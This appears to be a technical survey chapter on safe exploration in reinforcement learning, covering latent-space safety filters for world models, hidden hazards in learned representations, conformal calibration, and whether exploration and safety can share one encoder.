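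Side-effect penalties don't need labelled failures, but the objection can still apply to them. If falling down the stairwell leaves the robot unable to reach any other square, the penalty is close to its maximum the first time it falls. But to avoid that fall, the robot has to know beforehand that there is no way back up, and without a map or a model of the building, it can learn this only by falling.

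## Unsafe states hidden by a learned representation

A robot with a model of its building could find out in simulation that it cannot get back up the stairs. It can learn such a model, called a world model, from recorded experience. A world model has an encoder, which turns observations into a latent state, and a transition model, which predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. Dreamer, described earlier, trains its policy on sequences generated by a world model. Researchers now train latent safety filters the same way. These filters use the latent state to check each proposed action and substitute a backup action if the proposed one seems unsafe.

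In this section, an unsafe state is either a failure or a state from which the robot can no longer avoid one.

### Filters for failures nobody can write down

The best argument for latent safety filters is that they can handle failures that engineers can't describe with a formula. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a robot arm lifting an open bag of Skittles. If the arm yanks the bottom of the bag up too quickly, the sweets will spill even if it then slows down. Anyone can label a picture of a spill, but a formula for this failure would have to describe how all the sweets slide and fall.

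Their method has four steps:

1. Train a world model on recorded observations and actions, including random movements and failures.
2. Train a classifier ℓ(z) that is positive for the latent states of safe observations and negative for those of failures.
3. Compute a value for each latent state, V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max_a E[V(z′)] }, where z′ is the next latent state that the world model predicts for action a.
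4. Let the robot's usual policy act while V is positive. Otherwise, take the action with the highest V.

V is the lowest value of ℓ that the robot will meet if it takes the safest available actions from now on. A negative V means that it can't avoid failure. In the long one-way corridor that ends in the stairwell, a model that counts steps to a failure classifies the entrance as safe. Suppose ℓ is 1 in the corridor and −1 in the stairwell. Then V is min(1, −1) = −1 on the last square before the stairs, and it is also −1 on every earlier square, including the entrance. Just outside the entrance, V is 1 because the robot can still turn away.

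Nakamura and colleagues can't compute V exactly, because in one of their tasks the latent state has 544 numbers. They approximate it by reinforcement learning inside the world model, and add a discount factor so that the updates settle on a single answer:

V(z) = (1−γ)ℓ(z) + γ min{ ℓ(z), max_a E[V(z′)] }.

Discounting makes the filter somewhat short-sighted again. A corridor square k steps from the stairwell now has value 1 − 2γᵏ. With γ at 0.95, this is positive when k is 14 or more, so the filter would let the robot enter a longer corridor. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, set γ to 0.9999, which raises this threshold from 14 to about 6,900 steps.

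In simulation, Nakamura and colleagues' filter identified unsafe states with an F1 score of 0.984, where 1 is perfect, and reduced failures by 63.6 percent compared with a policy trained by imitation alone. On a real robot arm, it stopped a remote operator from spilling the Skittles. It didn't interfere with a good learned policy, made a worse one safer, and still worked when the researchers changed the colour of the bag and the background. The filter didn't require anyone to demonstrate how to recover from a bad grip.

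The world model still needs recordings of failures, but the robot can practise avoiding failures without causing new ones. Nakamura and colleagues point out that even a perfectly computed filter protects the robot only from failures as they appear in the learned representation.

### When two states share a latent state

A fiber is the set of true states that an encoder maps to the same latent state. Suppose the stairwell and a dark rug lie on the same fiber. Any check computed from the latent state then has the same input for both, so for any proposed action it gives the same answer in both places. Training a better classifier on the latent state can't change this. This is the wrong merge described in the first section, but it is harder to notice because there is no list of cells to inspect.

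One might hope that two such states would reveal their difference over time. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, describe a system in which they never do. Its state has two variables, x₁ and x₂, and the encoder keeps only x₁. With u as the control input, the variables change according to

dx₁/dt = u and dx₂/dt = bx₁ − ax₂.

The system is safe as long as h = 1 − x₁ − 0.5x₂ is at least zero. If a is negative, x₂ grows by itself, like the temperature of a battery that heats faster as it gets hotter.

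When a = −1, x₁ starts at 0, and the controller does nothing, x₁ stays at 0. If x₂ also starts at 0, it stays there and h is always 1. If x₂ starts at 0.1, then h = 1 − 0.05eᵗ, which reaches zero at about t = 3 and −6.4 at t = 5. The latent model, dx₁/dt = u, is exactly right in both cases, so there is no prediction error that could reveal the danger. A latent safety measure of 1 − x₁ stays at 1 even as the true state becomes less safe in the second case.

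Mootz and colleagues prove that for this system, no function of the latent state can serve as a safety certificate, meaning a measure that never overstates h. Even a monitor with the full history of latent states and actions can't detect the failure. The proof relies on x₂ never affecting x₁, growing without limit, and lowering h without limit. A fixed margin could cover the effect of x₂ if x₂ died away or if its reduction of h levelled off. If x₂ influenced x₁ with some strength c, the filter could estimate x₂ from how x₁ moves, but the calculation divides by c and so amplifies noise when c is small.

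The same thing can happen in cart-pole, a standard task in which a cart balances a pole on a track. Mootz and colleagues used an encoder that keeps only the pole's angle and angular speed. They started two runs with the same pole position but different cart positions and speeds. The encoder produced identical latent histories for both runs, but the carts crossed opposite ends of the track, one after 9.0 seconds and the other after 1.8 seconds.

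### How much safety a fiber can hide

Most encoders hide something less drastic, so it helps to measure how much. Mootz and colleagues choose a reference state x_z on each fiber and define the fiber defect D(z) as the largest value of

h(x_z) − h(x)

over all states x on the fiber that the system can reach. It is the most by which the true state can be less safe than the reference state.

Now suppose φ(z) is a latent safety measure that never exceeds h(x_z). Since h(x) is at least h(x_z) − D(z), it is also at least φ(z) − D(z). The controller tries to keep φ from falling below zero, but errors in the latent model can push it down to −Lε/α. Here ε is the largest error in the predicted motion of the latent state, L is the steepest slope of φ, and α sets how fast the controller lets φ approach zero. This gives the transfer bound

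h(x) ≥ −(Lε/α + D̄),

where D̄ is the largest fiber defect. A negative lower limit doesn't guarantee safety, but it shows how much extra margin the filter must keep.

A hidden variable can cause a failure even if it is stable. In the two-variable system, the latent measure is always 0.5 when x₁ is held at 0.5, b is 1, and x₂ starts anywhere between −0.5 and 0.8. If a is 0.8, x₂ never exceeds 0.8, the defect relative to x₂ = 0 is 0.4, and h stays at or above 0.1. If a is 0.4, x₂ settles at 1.25, the defect is 0.625, and h falls to −0.125.

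Mootz and colleagues tested the idea on 60 small cart-pole encoders. All learned to predict how the latent state moves and to imitate an expert's actions. Half also had a safety readout, an extra training loss that pushes the encoder to keep enough information to recover the cart's position. The researchers called an estimated bound usable if some of the track remained safe after they subtracted both margins.

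| | Plain encoders | With safety readout |
|---|---|---|
| Error in recovered cart position | 13.9 cm | 0.6 cm |
| Average error of the latent model | 0.96 | 1.29 |
| Median estimated fiber defect | 0.803 | 0.032 |
| Encoders with a usable estimated bound | 0 of 29 | 29 of 30 |

Choosing encoders by the accuracy of their latent models would have favored the plain ones, but no plain encoder had a usable bound at any rate tested. The last row is for α = 4. At α = 1, only 3 of the 30 readout encoders had a usable bound. One plain encoder was excluded because its cart left the track.

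All 59 controllers kept the cart on the track, so these results concern only how strong a guarantee a bound can give. The bounds are also estimated from samples, so they don't certify any encoder. The encoders received the cart's true physical state, which a robot relying on a camera doesn't have.

### What conformal calibration guarantees

Engineers can limit how often a filter accepts a hazardous action even without access to the true state. Conformal calibration does this by setting the filter's threshold from recorded hazards that were not used in training.

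Suppose a classifier gives every proposed action a danger score, and a filter refuses any action whose score reaches a threshold. To let through at most a fraction δ of hazards, the engineer scores n recorded hazards and sets the threshold to the k-th smallest score, where k is δ(n+1) rounded down. With 598 hazards and δ at 2 percent, k is 11. A new hazard from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 599 places in the ranking, so the chance that it scores below the threshold and is accepted is at most 11/599, or about 1.8 percent.

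This works for any encoder and any classifier, even a bad one. But if the classifier gives hazards and safe actions similar scores, the threshold has to be so low that the filter also blocks many safe actions.

The guarantee also applies only to a single decision, averaged over possible calibration sets and new hazards. If a robot's policy proposes 50 hazardous actions and each has an independent 2 percent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64 percent. Refusing an action prevents harm only if the backup action keeps the robot in a state from which it can recover.

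Most importantly, the guarantee holds only if new hazards come from the same source as the recorded ones. Kim and colleagues calibrated their filter on spills caused by the policy it would later check, so the guarantee covers that policy's hazardous actions under the same conditions. If the recorded hazards come from random actions, the guarantee doesn't cover the actions a planner chooses.

### The cost in refused actions

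Calibration sets the rate at which the filter accepts hazardous actions, but the filter still has to refuse some safe ones. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, measure how many of these refusals are due to the latent state. Two recorded images almost never produce exactly the same latent state, so the paper groups similar latent states and actions into cells. The overlap is the share of safe recorded transitions whose cell also contains a hazardous one.

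Suppose there are 100 safe transitions. Sixty are in a cell without hazards, 30 share a cell with one hazard, and 10 share a cell with twenty, so the overlap is 40 percent. A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no recorded hazard must refuse both cells that contain hazards, including their 40 safe transitions. The same argument proves the general case. If cell j contains aⱼ safe transitions and bⱼ hazards, the filter must refuse every cell with bⱼ ≥ 1, so the number of safe transitions it refuses is at least the sum of aⱼ over those cells. This sum divided by the total number of safe transitions is the overlap. A filter that refuses only those cells reaches this minimum.

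The study uses overlap to compare three ways of building a filter. The first trains a classifier on the latent state of an ordinary world model, which the planner also uses. The second adds the safety labels to the world model's training, much as Safe SLAC trains its encoder to predict costs. The third leaves the world model unchanged and trains a separate encoder on the safety labels.

The researchers tested the filters in a simulated maze where a planner steers a ball to a goal. A block is placed at random and is visible only in the camera images. Each action is a series of five pushes, and if the filter refuses an action, the ball brakes. An action is hazardous if the ball touches a wall or the block during the pushes or while braking afterwards. The researchers recorded 3,000 episodes of random actions and calibrated all three filters to accept 2 percent of hazardous actions.

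They also created 600 pairs of scenes that differ only in the block's position, which makes the same action hazardous in one scene and safe in the other. A filter tells a pair apart if it rejects the action in the scene where it is hazardous and accepts it in the other.

| | Planner's latent | Jointly trained latent | Separate safety latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 0.96–0.97 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.44–0.46 |
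| Safe actions refused | 0.302 | 0.318 | 0.161 |
| Hazards accepted | 0.018 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| Hazards due to the block accepted | 0.153 | 0.116 | 0.029 |
| Scene pairs told apart | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.86 |
| Goals reached | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| Episodes ending in wall contact | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.06 |

The separate encoder did best on nearly every measure. With its filter, the planner reached as many goals as it did with no filter. Without a filter, 37 percent of episodes ended in contact with a wall and 11 percent in contact with the block. The other two filters led to fewer wall contacts than the separate encoder's filter, probably in part because they often braked until time ran out.

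In the scene pairs, moving the block changed the planner's latent so little that the filter made the same decision for both scenes in every pair, refusing both actions in 484 pairs and accepting both in 116. The block was in the images, but the encoder had left it out of the latent. This filter accepted only 1.8 percent of all hazards, as expected from its calibration, but 15.3 percent of those caused by the block. A low acceptance rate over all hazards can hide a kind of hazard that the filter can't detect.

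Adding safety labels to the world model helped surprisingly little. But both world models come from a single training run, and giving the labels more weight might have changed the result. The study covers only one environment and one world model. The filters were also calibrated on random actions, so the 2 percent limit doesn't apply to the planner's proposals in the last two rows.

Overlap, like visit counts, depends on how finely the latent states are grouped. With twice as many groups, it fell to between 0.84 and 0.86 for the planner's latent and to 0.37 for the separate one. The ranking of filters by refusals also depends on the calibration level. When the filters were allowed to accept 20 percent of hazards, all three refused about 4 percent of safe actions.

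### Bad latent or bad classifier

Low overlap doesn't guarantee a good filter, because the classifier can also make errors. When Mootz and colleagues gave the same kind of classifier the true state, including the block's position, it rejected 25.9 percent of safe actions. That is more than with the separate safety latent, even though the true state leaves nothing out.

Nakamura and colleagues and others judge a filter by its results, which combine these sources of error. Li and Shen (2026), in *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control*, separate them. A representation is decision-sufficient if the best possible controller that uses it does as well as the best one that knows the full state. They divide any shortfall into three parts:

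- the information gap, which remains even with the best possible rule for using the representation
- the accessibility gap, which arises because the controller can use only certain kinds of rules
- the fitting gap, which arises because training doesn't find the best of those rules.

Only a different representation can close the information gap. Li and Shen tested controllers that use a few features extracted from a language model's internal activations to choose whether the model should help with a request, ask for more information or decline. In one test with 16 features, on a loss scale from 0 to 1, the information gap was 0.060, the accessibility gap was 0.047 and the fitting gap was 0.022. More training could have removed only the fitting gap, about a sixth of the total.

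In another test, human raters scored the responses to 96 requests. The controller received the text of the policy it had to follow and two on/off features. The best possible rule using only these inputs had an average loss about 0.11 higher than a controller with full information. These figures describe only the recorded responses and don't predict the loss on new ones.

Li and Shen also show that checking states in pairs can miss a conflict. Suppose the acceptable responses are to ask or help in state A, ask or decline in state B, and decline or help in state C. Any two of these states have an acceptable response in common, but all three together don't. If they share a representation, then in at least one of them even a controller that chooses at random has at least a one-in-three chance of responding wrongly. Li and Shen constructed this example. They also found a similar case in natural-language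 requests, but it didn't hold up when they retested it.

They prove that with m possible responses, every conflict contains a conflict among at most m states. A filter that can only accept or refuse has two responses, so pairs of states, such as the maze scenes, are enough to reveal its conflicts. Pairs may not be enough if the controller also has to choose among several backup actions.

### Dangers the camera doesn't show

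A separate encoder can recover information that the planner's encoder drops, but only if the observation contains it. Kim and colleagues studied what happens when it doesn't. They use "estimation gap" for cases where the observation doesn't reveal whether the robot is violating a safety rule now, and "prediction gap" for cases where a failure is visible once it happens but can't be reliably forecast from the observation.

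To create an estimation gap, a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate. The filter had to lift the pan before the wax exceeded 72 °C. It did so in all 20 trials with both an ordinary camera and an infrared camera, but failed to lift the pan in 85 percent of trials with the ordinary camera alone.

A simple classifier labelled 87 percent of the ordinary camera's images correctly, but this overstated how well the camera distinguished safe from unsafe states, because most images showed safe ones. When both classes counted equally, accuracy was only 63 percent. Kim and colleagues recommend estimating how much of the uncertainty about the safety label an observation removes. This was 22 percent for the ordinary camera and 80 percent for infrared.

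In a simulated version of the task, a vehicle heats up inside a hot zone but looks burnt in the camera image only after it leaves. A filter trained on these images alone made the vehicle stop inside the zone, where it overheated without ever looking burnt. When the filter also had infrared images, it drove the vehicle out in time.

As a partial remedy, Kim and colleagues trained a world model that receives only ordinary images but has to predict the infrared images too. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, although it acted earlier and at more variable temperatures than the filter with both cameras. The ordinary images still didn't show how hot the wax was, but the model had probably learned that lifting the pan cools the wax.

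In the experiment on the prediction gap, a robot poured from an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice, and the safety rule was not to spill any. In 50 trials with a full bottle, a world model that used only the camera assigned a failure probability below 20 percent to more than half of the movements that caused a spill. A model that also used a touch sensor made this mistake only once.

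Conformal calibration corrected the overconfidence but made the camera-only filter very cautious. With a target of 12 percent, both filters allowed a spill in 14 percent of trials with a full bottle. When the bottle was empty, so pouring was harmless, the filter with touch allowed pouring 60 percent of the time and the camera-only filter 18 percent.

### When the world model predicts wrongly

A filter can also fail because the world model's predictions are wrong. One response is to train several predictors and treat states where they disagree as unsafe. However, *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) shows that all the predictors can be wrong in the same way. In one simulation, a car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training when it entered a slippery zone. The predictors' disagreement stayed low throughout, and the car hit an obstacle.

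Cao and Bansal instead measure the world model's prediction error directly. At each step, their filter computes this error as the distance between the latent state the world model predicted and the one the encoder infers from the new observation. The filter uses recent errors to set a radius around the next predicted state, and evaluates the proposed action by the lowest V within that radius. When predictions are good, the radius is small and the filter hardly interferes.

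Adaptive conformal inference adjusts the radius by setting it to a quantile of past errors, so that a share α_t of them would exceed it. In these experiments, α_t falls by 0.04 whenever a new error exceeds the radius and rises by 0.01 otherwise. The two changes balance when errors exceed the radius one time in five. A fixed upper limit on the radius, set from earlier recordings, stops the filter from considering latent states too far away to be realistic.

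In the slippery zone, the error rose sharply and the filter steered the car away in time. Cao and Bansal replayed recorded movements under several filters on a real robot arm that had to throw a tomato into a bin with a dustpan. When the world model received delayed images, the best competing filter prevented only half as many failures as theirs. In a simulated task with a vase, a filter based on disagreement had fewer failures than theirs when the researchers disturbed the world model, but it often left the task unfinished.

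The guarantee is weak, and it limits how often errors exceed the radius rather than how often the robot fails. With the settings of the vase task, there is a 95 percent probability that errors exceed the radius in at most a fraction 0.30 + 17/N of an episode's N steps, which is 47 percent for an episode of 100 steps. The guarantee also assumes that new episodes resemble the recorded ones, which may no longer be true once the filter starts to intervene.

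Prediction error is useful only if the latent state contains what the model gets wrong. In the two-variable system, the latent prediction is exact at every step, so the error stays at zero and cannot make the filter more conservative as h falls.

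## Whether one representation can serve both exploration and safety

A safety filter cannot detect a hazard that its encoder leaves out, yet leaving the hazard out can improve exploration. The enemy-position test of Tang and colleagues, described earlier, is an example from Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent has to dodge enemies to survive. The agent scored 1,672 when SmartHash recorded enemy positions, 3,112 when random numbers replaced them, and 5,661 with neither. Accurate positions probably did more harm than random numbers because they rewarded the agent for staying to watch an enemy, whereas random numbers make states look new wherever the agent is.

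The test shows that a good code for counting can omit something the agent needs to survive. Leaving it out worked here because only the counts depended on the code. The policy took the game's whole memory as input, so it could still learn to dodge. The test can't show whether a safety check would have worked with any of the three codes, because Tang and colleagues measured scores rather than deaths or missed hazards. They also tested only one game, with five runs per version.

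Even the best code recorded one danger, whether the deadly beams in some rooms were on. That single bit at most doubles the number of cells, while recording which of a hundred positions an enemy is in can multiply it by a hundred. One bit for "enemy within reach" might have been enough for safety without hindering exploration much, but the test didn't include such a code.

### The two merging errors in numbers

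Suppose a robot has visited a cell 1,000 times without a failure. If each visit had a failure probability of p, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1−p)¹⁰⁰⁰. That chance drops to 5 percent when p is about 0.3 percent, so the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.3 percent. Suppose also that only 10 of the visits were to the cell's dangerous edge. The next table shows how the limit and the exploration bonus β/√n depend on which visits are counted together.

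| | Visits | Upper limit on failure rate | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole cell | 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.03β |
| Edge counted separately | 10 | 26% | 0.32β |
| Every visit in its own cell | 1 | 95% | β |

Merging the edge with the rest of the cell lowers the limit on its failure rate from 26 to 0.3 percent and its bonus by a factor of ten. The merged limit can still be correct for the cell as a whole. Suppose the robot falls on 20 percent of its visits to the edge and never elsewhere. Ten safe visits to the edge would not be very unusual, with a probability of 11 percent. The failure rate for the whole cell would be 0.2 percent, which is within the limit, but the robot's safety at the edge depends on the 20 percent rate there.

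If every visit gets its own cell, everything looks both new and dangerous, as it does when the robot counts raw images.

Exploration can recover from some needless splitting. If a representation divides every cell into 100 equal parts, each with a hundredth of the visits, all bonuses grow tenfold, and the designer can undo this by dividing β by ten. Uneven splitting is worse for exploration because it makes some places look new for much longer than others, as with the enemy positions. For safety, the same equal split raises the failure limit for our cell from 0.3 to 26 percent, and the only ways to lower it are to collect more data or accept less confidence.

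Exploration and safety conflict even when the representation correctly separates the edge from the floor around it. Once the edge has its own visit count, its exploration bonus is ten times that of the surrounding floor, which encourages the agent to go there unless a safety rule prevents it.

### Shared or separate encoders

One argument for a shared encoder is that failure data is scarce. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) uses 720 recordings of a robot arm playing Jenga, only 90 of which show failures. A shared encoder can learn from all 720 what blocks and grippers look like. A small safety network can then use the 90 failures to learn which situations lead to a collapse.

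*LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026) shares an encoder in this way. One network estimates future reward from the latent state, and another estimates future safety costs. Both train the encoder through a joint loss, in which a weight λ_c sets how much errors in the safety estimate count. This trains the encoder to keep information that either network needs. But if its capacity is limited and λ_c is small, the encoder can still discard information about a rare hazard to predict rewards slightly better.

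Sharing a representation also keeps the planner and the safety check consistent. If both use the same world model, the planner can simulate a sequence of actions, estimate its reward and danger from the same latent states, and discard a dangerous plan before acting. A planner that doesn't represent the hazard may keep proposing actions that a separate filter blocks. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (2026) gives its task policy and its safety policy the same input, called the information state. The safety critic helps to train the task policy and also replaces its unsafe actions, so the task policy can learn to avoid most of the actions that would be replaced.

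The argument for separate encoders is that different tasks need different information. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin and McInroe, 2025) compared shared and separate encoders for an ordinary agent's actor, which chooses actions, and critic, which estimates value. With separate encoders, the actor's tended to keep information relevant to actions, while the critic's specialised in value and in how the environment changes. Neither part was a safety check, but the result shows that even two closely related tasks can favour different information in an encoder.

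Separate encoders can also learn from different data at different times. Doan and colleagues train their safety encoder before the main policy, so later changes to the policy can't alter what the encoder treats as dangerous. The steps-to-cost model of Mani and colleagues worked best with data from several past policies.

The maze study in the previous section also favours separate representations. The filter with its own safety encoder did best both at catching the block and at letting the planner reach its goal, so any loss of consistency did little harm there.

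A compromise is to share a detailed encoder and compute different counts from it. Tang and colleagues' agent worked roughly like this, since its policy used the full memory and its counts used a few entries. The shared encoder must keep everything that either task needs, because a program can drop enemy positions from a detailed latent state but can't recover information about a forklift that an inverse model has left out. Learning such an encoder may use up some of the data that sharing was supposed to save.

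### The same novelty signal with opposite signs

Exploration and safety can share a measure of novelty as well as an encoder. An agent adds this measure to its reward when exploring, and can subtract it in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't try anything new. Rezaeifar, Dadashi and colleagues (2021) call the subtraction anti-exploration in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration*.

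The penalty is meant to counter an offline agent's tendency to overestimate the value of actions that the recordings never show. An agent that explores would try such an action, see the poor result and correct the estimate, but an offline agent can't. The error then spreads to earlier states, because the agent estimates the value of an action partly from the best action available in the next state.

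Where the agent subtracts the penalty matters. Suppose the next state offers a recorded action worth 5 and an unrecorded one that the network wrongly values at 12. Let the immediate reward be 0 and the discount factor γ be 0.95. The novelty bonus b is 0 for recorded actions and 10 for the unrecorded one. Subtracting b from the immediate reward gives a target of

0 − 0 + 0.95 × 12 = 11.4,

so the error remains. The penalty has no effect because the agent trains only on recorded steps, all of which are familiar. Rezaeifar and colleagues therefore subtract it from the value of the next action:

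0 + 0.95 × max(5 − 0, 12 − 10) = 4.75.

If the agent could compute the value of every state and action exactly, both versions would lead to the same policy. When the agent has just recorded data, only the second version helps.

A novelty measure that works as a bonus may not work as a penalty. Rezaeifar and colleagues tried random network distillation as a penalty, but it performed poorly and didn't separate recorded actions from others well enough. They suggest this is because it was designed for images and a small set of actions, while their simulated robots had continuous controls. They used the reconstruction error of an autoencoder instead, and their agent was competitive with the best offline methods of the time. *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2023) later revisited the rejected measure.

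### Novelty as an alarm

Seo and colleagues use novelty as a warning sign in a latent safety filter. They start with the filter of Nakamura and colleagues, which treats latent states as failures if they resemble recorded failures. Such a filter can miss dangers that aren't in the recordings. In one example, a simulated car drives into a forbidden area. The world model has no training data from that area, so it predicts that the car will jump to a safe place.

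The UNISafe method adds an ensemble of networks that each predict a probability distribution over the next latent state. The uncertainty u is the entropy (a measure of spread) of the combined predictions minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. If every network predicts the same wide range of outcomes, u is zero, because the networks agree that the outcome is random. If each confidently predicts something different, u is large, which suggests a lack of data. An explorer also needs to distinguish randomness from a lack of data to avoid being distracted by a noisy television.

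The filter then replaces the safety score ℓ(z) with

min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) },

where ε is the alarm threshold and κ is a positive scaling factor. With κ at 1, ε at 0.5 and u at 0.7, a latent state that looks safe with ℓ = 1 gets a score of −0.2 and counts as a failure. The filter then computes its long-run value V as before, so it also steers the robot away from situations that would force it into unfamiliar ones.

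In one test with the simulated car, all 1,000 training recordings were safe and stayed out of the forbidden area. UNISafe correctly identified 95 percent of unsafe states and 93 percent of safe ones. An alternative that measured only how unusual the latent state was identified just 56 percent of unsafe states. The world model tends to turn unfamiliar situations into familiar-looking latent states, so the alarm has to check the combination of state and action. Counting visits to latent states alone would miss unfamiliar situations for the same reason.

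Seo and colleagues also tested UNISafe on a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without toppling the top one. The table gives results for 1,000 starting positions.

| | Succeeded safely | Failed | Ran out of time | Actions the filter replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Filter for known failures | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
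| UNISafe without separating out randomness | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

The alarm prevented a third of the failures that still occurred with the older filter, but it intervened about five times as often. When the uncertainty measure included ordinary randomness, the robot often failed to finish.

Seo and colleagues set ε by conformal calibration on familiar recordings, because they can't have recordings of unseen hazards. The guarantee therefore limits false alarms on familiar data but doesn't limit missed dangers. The alarm also depends on the encoder. If the latent state leaves out the forklift, the networks can all make similar predictions, and u stays low. As future work, Seo and colleagues suggest using the same uncertainty as an exploration reward, to collect data where the world model is weak.

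### Optimism about reward and pessimism about cost

Constrained algorithms can use both signs at once. The algorithm of Liu and colleagues from the first section is optimistic about reward and pessimistic about cost, because it adds a margin to both estimates. A single visit count determines both margins, but with different weights. The cost margin is 1 + |S|H times a common term proportional to 1/√n, where |S| is the number of states and H the number of steps per episode. The reward margin is larger than the cost margin by a factor of

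1 + 4H/(τ − c⁰),

where τ is the budget and c⁰ is the cost of the known safe policy. For 20-step episodes and a gap of 2, this factor is 41.

The reward margin must be larger because pessimism can rule out the best policy while that policy's cost is still uncertain. The agent can use a mixture of the safe policy and the best one, and the extra optimism makes up for the reward this mixture loses. Yu and colleagues' algorithm has tighter margins, but its extra optimism also grows as the gap shrinks.

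Both margins must be wide enough to cover the true values for every state and action with high probability. This requires each count to include only visits with the same reward, cost and transition probabilities. In the merged cell above, the cost margin is based on 1,000 visits, although the agent has only ten visits' worth of evidence about the edge. The algorithm can then permit a policy that goes to the edge, and its guarantee no longer applies. Counts that are too high also end exploration too early. For both exploration and safety, it is therefore better for a count to be too low than too high, even when the two require different groupings of states.

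With continuous states, algorithms can use a model's uncertainty σ instead of a count, as *ActSafe* does (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024). Its agent starts with policies known to be safe and chooses those likely to take it where σ is high, as long as their worst plausible cost stays within budget. As σ falls, the agent can show that more policies are safe. An agent that only maximised reward might never collect this data, because finding a better policy can require visiting states with little reward. After a fixed number of episodes, ActSafe switches to maximising reward.

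Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) combine the two phases in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*. Their algorithm, SOOPER, plans with

reward: r(s,a) + λ₁σ(s,a)
cost: c(s,a) + λ₂σ(s,a),

where λ₁ and λ₂ are positive weights. Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far to the pessimistic cost of taking the action and then following a cautious backup policy. Suppose the budget is 10, the agent has used 4, and the model predicts a further discounted cost of 5. The total is 9, so the action goes ahead. If uncertainty adds 2, the total is 11 and the backup policy takes over. When the agent plans, it treats a takeover as the end of the episode and credits itself with a cautious estimate of the reward the backup policy would earn. It therefore learns to avoid takeovers when it can safely do better.

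*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) compares the best reward the agent could get under optimistic assumptions with the reward it can guarantee under pessimistic ones. The difference is the most that further exploration could add, which helps the agent decide when to stop exploring.

These methods provide the best evidence that one representation can serve both purposes. ActSafe learns an ensemble of latent world models from images and uses the disagreement among them to set both the exploration reward and the safety margin. On simulated navigation tasks, it broke the safety limit much less than earlier methods, though it earned slightly less reward than the best of them. On three navigation tasks with rare rewards, it did far better than an agent without an exploration bonus and exceeded the limit only once. SOOPER stayed within its limits in every reported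 task, including one with a real race car, where it roughly doubled the backup policy's reward.

But the guarantees assume that σ covers the model's true errors, and an encoder that leaves out a hazard can make the model overconfident. ActSafe's image experiments also began with 200,000 steps without safety penalties, because a network with random weights can't estimate danger. SOOPER's only image task was a cart-pole with forbidden zones at the sides, and its encoder came from a policy already trained on a modified version of the task. Controlling the pole requires information about the cart's movement, so exploration and safety needed much the same information.

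### An experiment that would decide the question

To find out whether one representation can serve both purposes, researchers would have to measure how well the same encoders support exploration and how often they miss hazards. None of the experiments above does this. Tang and colleagues changed the representation but measured only the score. The maze study compared encoders for safety, but its training data came from random actions, so it didn't test exploration. The experiments with ActSafe and SOOPER measured reward and safety but didn't compare shared with separate encoders.

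A suitable environment would contain a harmless moving distraction and a dangerous object that moves by itself. Researchers would train separate encoders on reconstruction, action prediction, reward prediction and safety labels, plus one trained jointly for exploration and safety. They would then freeze each encoder and use it with the same exploration bonus and the same kind of safety classifier. To measure exploration, they would count how many of the safely reachable states the agent finds in a fixed number of steps. To measure safety, they would set every classifier to reject the same share of safe actions and compare how many dangerous actions each one accepts, counting each type of hazard separately. The safety test would need its own fixed set of hazards, since an agent that explores badly might never meet any.

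When comparing one shared encoder with two separate ones, the two together should also have no more parameters, recordings or safety labels than the shared one. Otherwise, they might do better only because of the extra resources. If the shared encoder matched the best specialized encoder on each measure across several environments, there would be little reason to train two. If the encoders that explored best kept missing the moving hazard, and joint training didn't fix this without hurting exploration, the safety check would need its own encoder.

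## Whether a representation can be learned before the states have been visited

The experiment described above would train its encoders on existing recordings. A robot in a new building has no such recordings, so it has to learn the encoder while it explores. But the encoder can learn only from states the robot has reached, and the robot relies on the encoder to recognise which states are new. If an encoder trained in one corridor maps all the rooms beyond that corridor to the same latent state, the robot will visit one room and treat the others as familiar.

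The circular problem is worse for unsafe states, which in this section means failures such as falling down the stairwell. A robot can collect the examples it lacks of new rooms by visiting them, but it should never collect examples of falls.

Exploration and representation learning each depend on the other. Researchers can prove that alternating between them solves this problem under some assumptions, but that no efficient method exists under others.

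### One step beyond the known states

The most favourable setting is the block MDP, the model to which Efroni and colleagues added exogenous noise. It has a limited number of hidden states. At each step the current hidden state generates a random observation that no other state can generate. Each observation therefore determines its hidden state, but the agent doesn't know the rule that connects them. The sixteen-square floor seen through a camera is a block MDP if no two squares can produce the same image, however much the light varies.

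Misra, Henaff and colleagues (2019), in *Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning*, introduced an algorithm for this setting called HOMER. It works through the episode one time step at a time. Suppose it already has policies that reach every hidden state possible at the previous step. It then does the following:

1. The agent picks one of these policies at random, follows it, and takes a random action a. It records the observations before and after the action, x and x′.
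2. The program makes a training set of real transitions and fake ones, in which x′ comes from a different recording.
3. It trains a classifier to tell real from fake. The classifier receives x′ only as one of N codes, which an encoder learns at the same time.
4. For each code, the agent learns a policy that earns a reward of 1 for reaching that code at the current step.

The new policies are the starting point for the next time step. HOMER only has to follow them to states it can already reach and then take one random action, so it never needs an encoder for states far beyond those it has visited.

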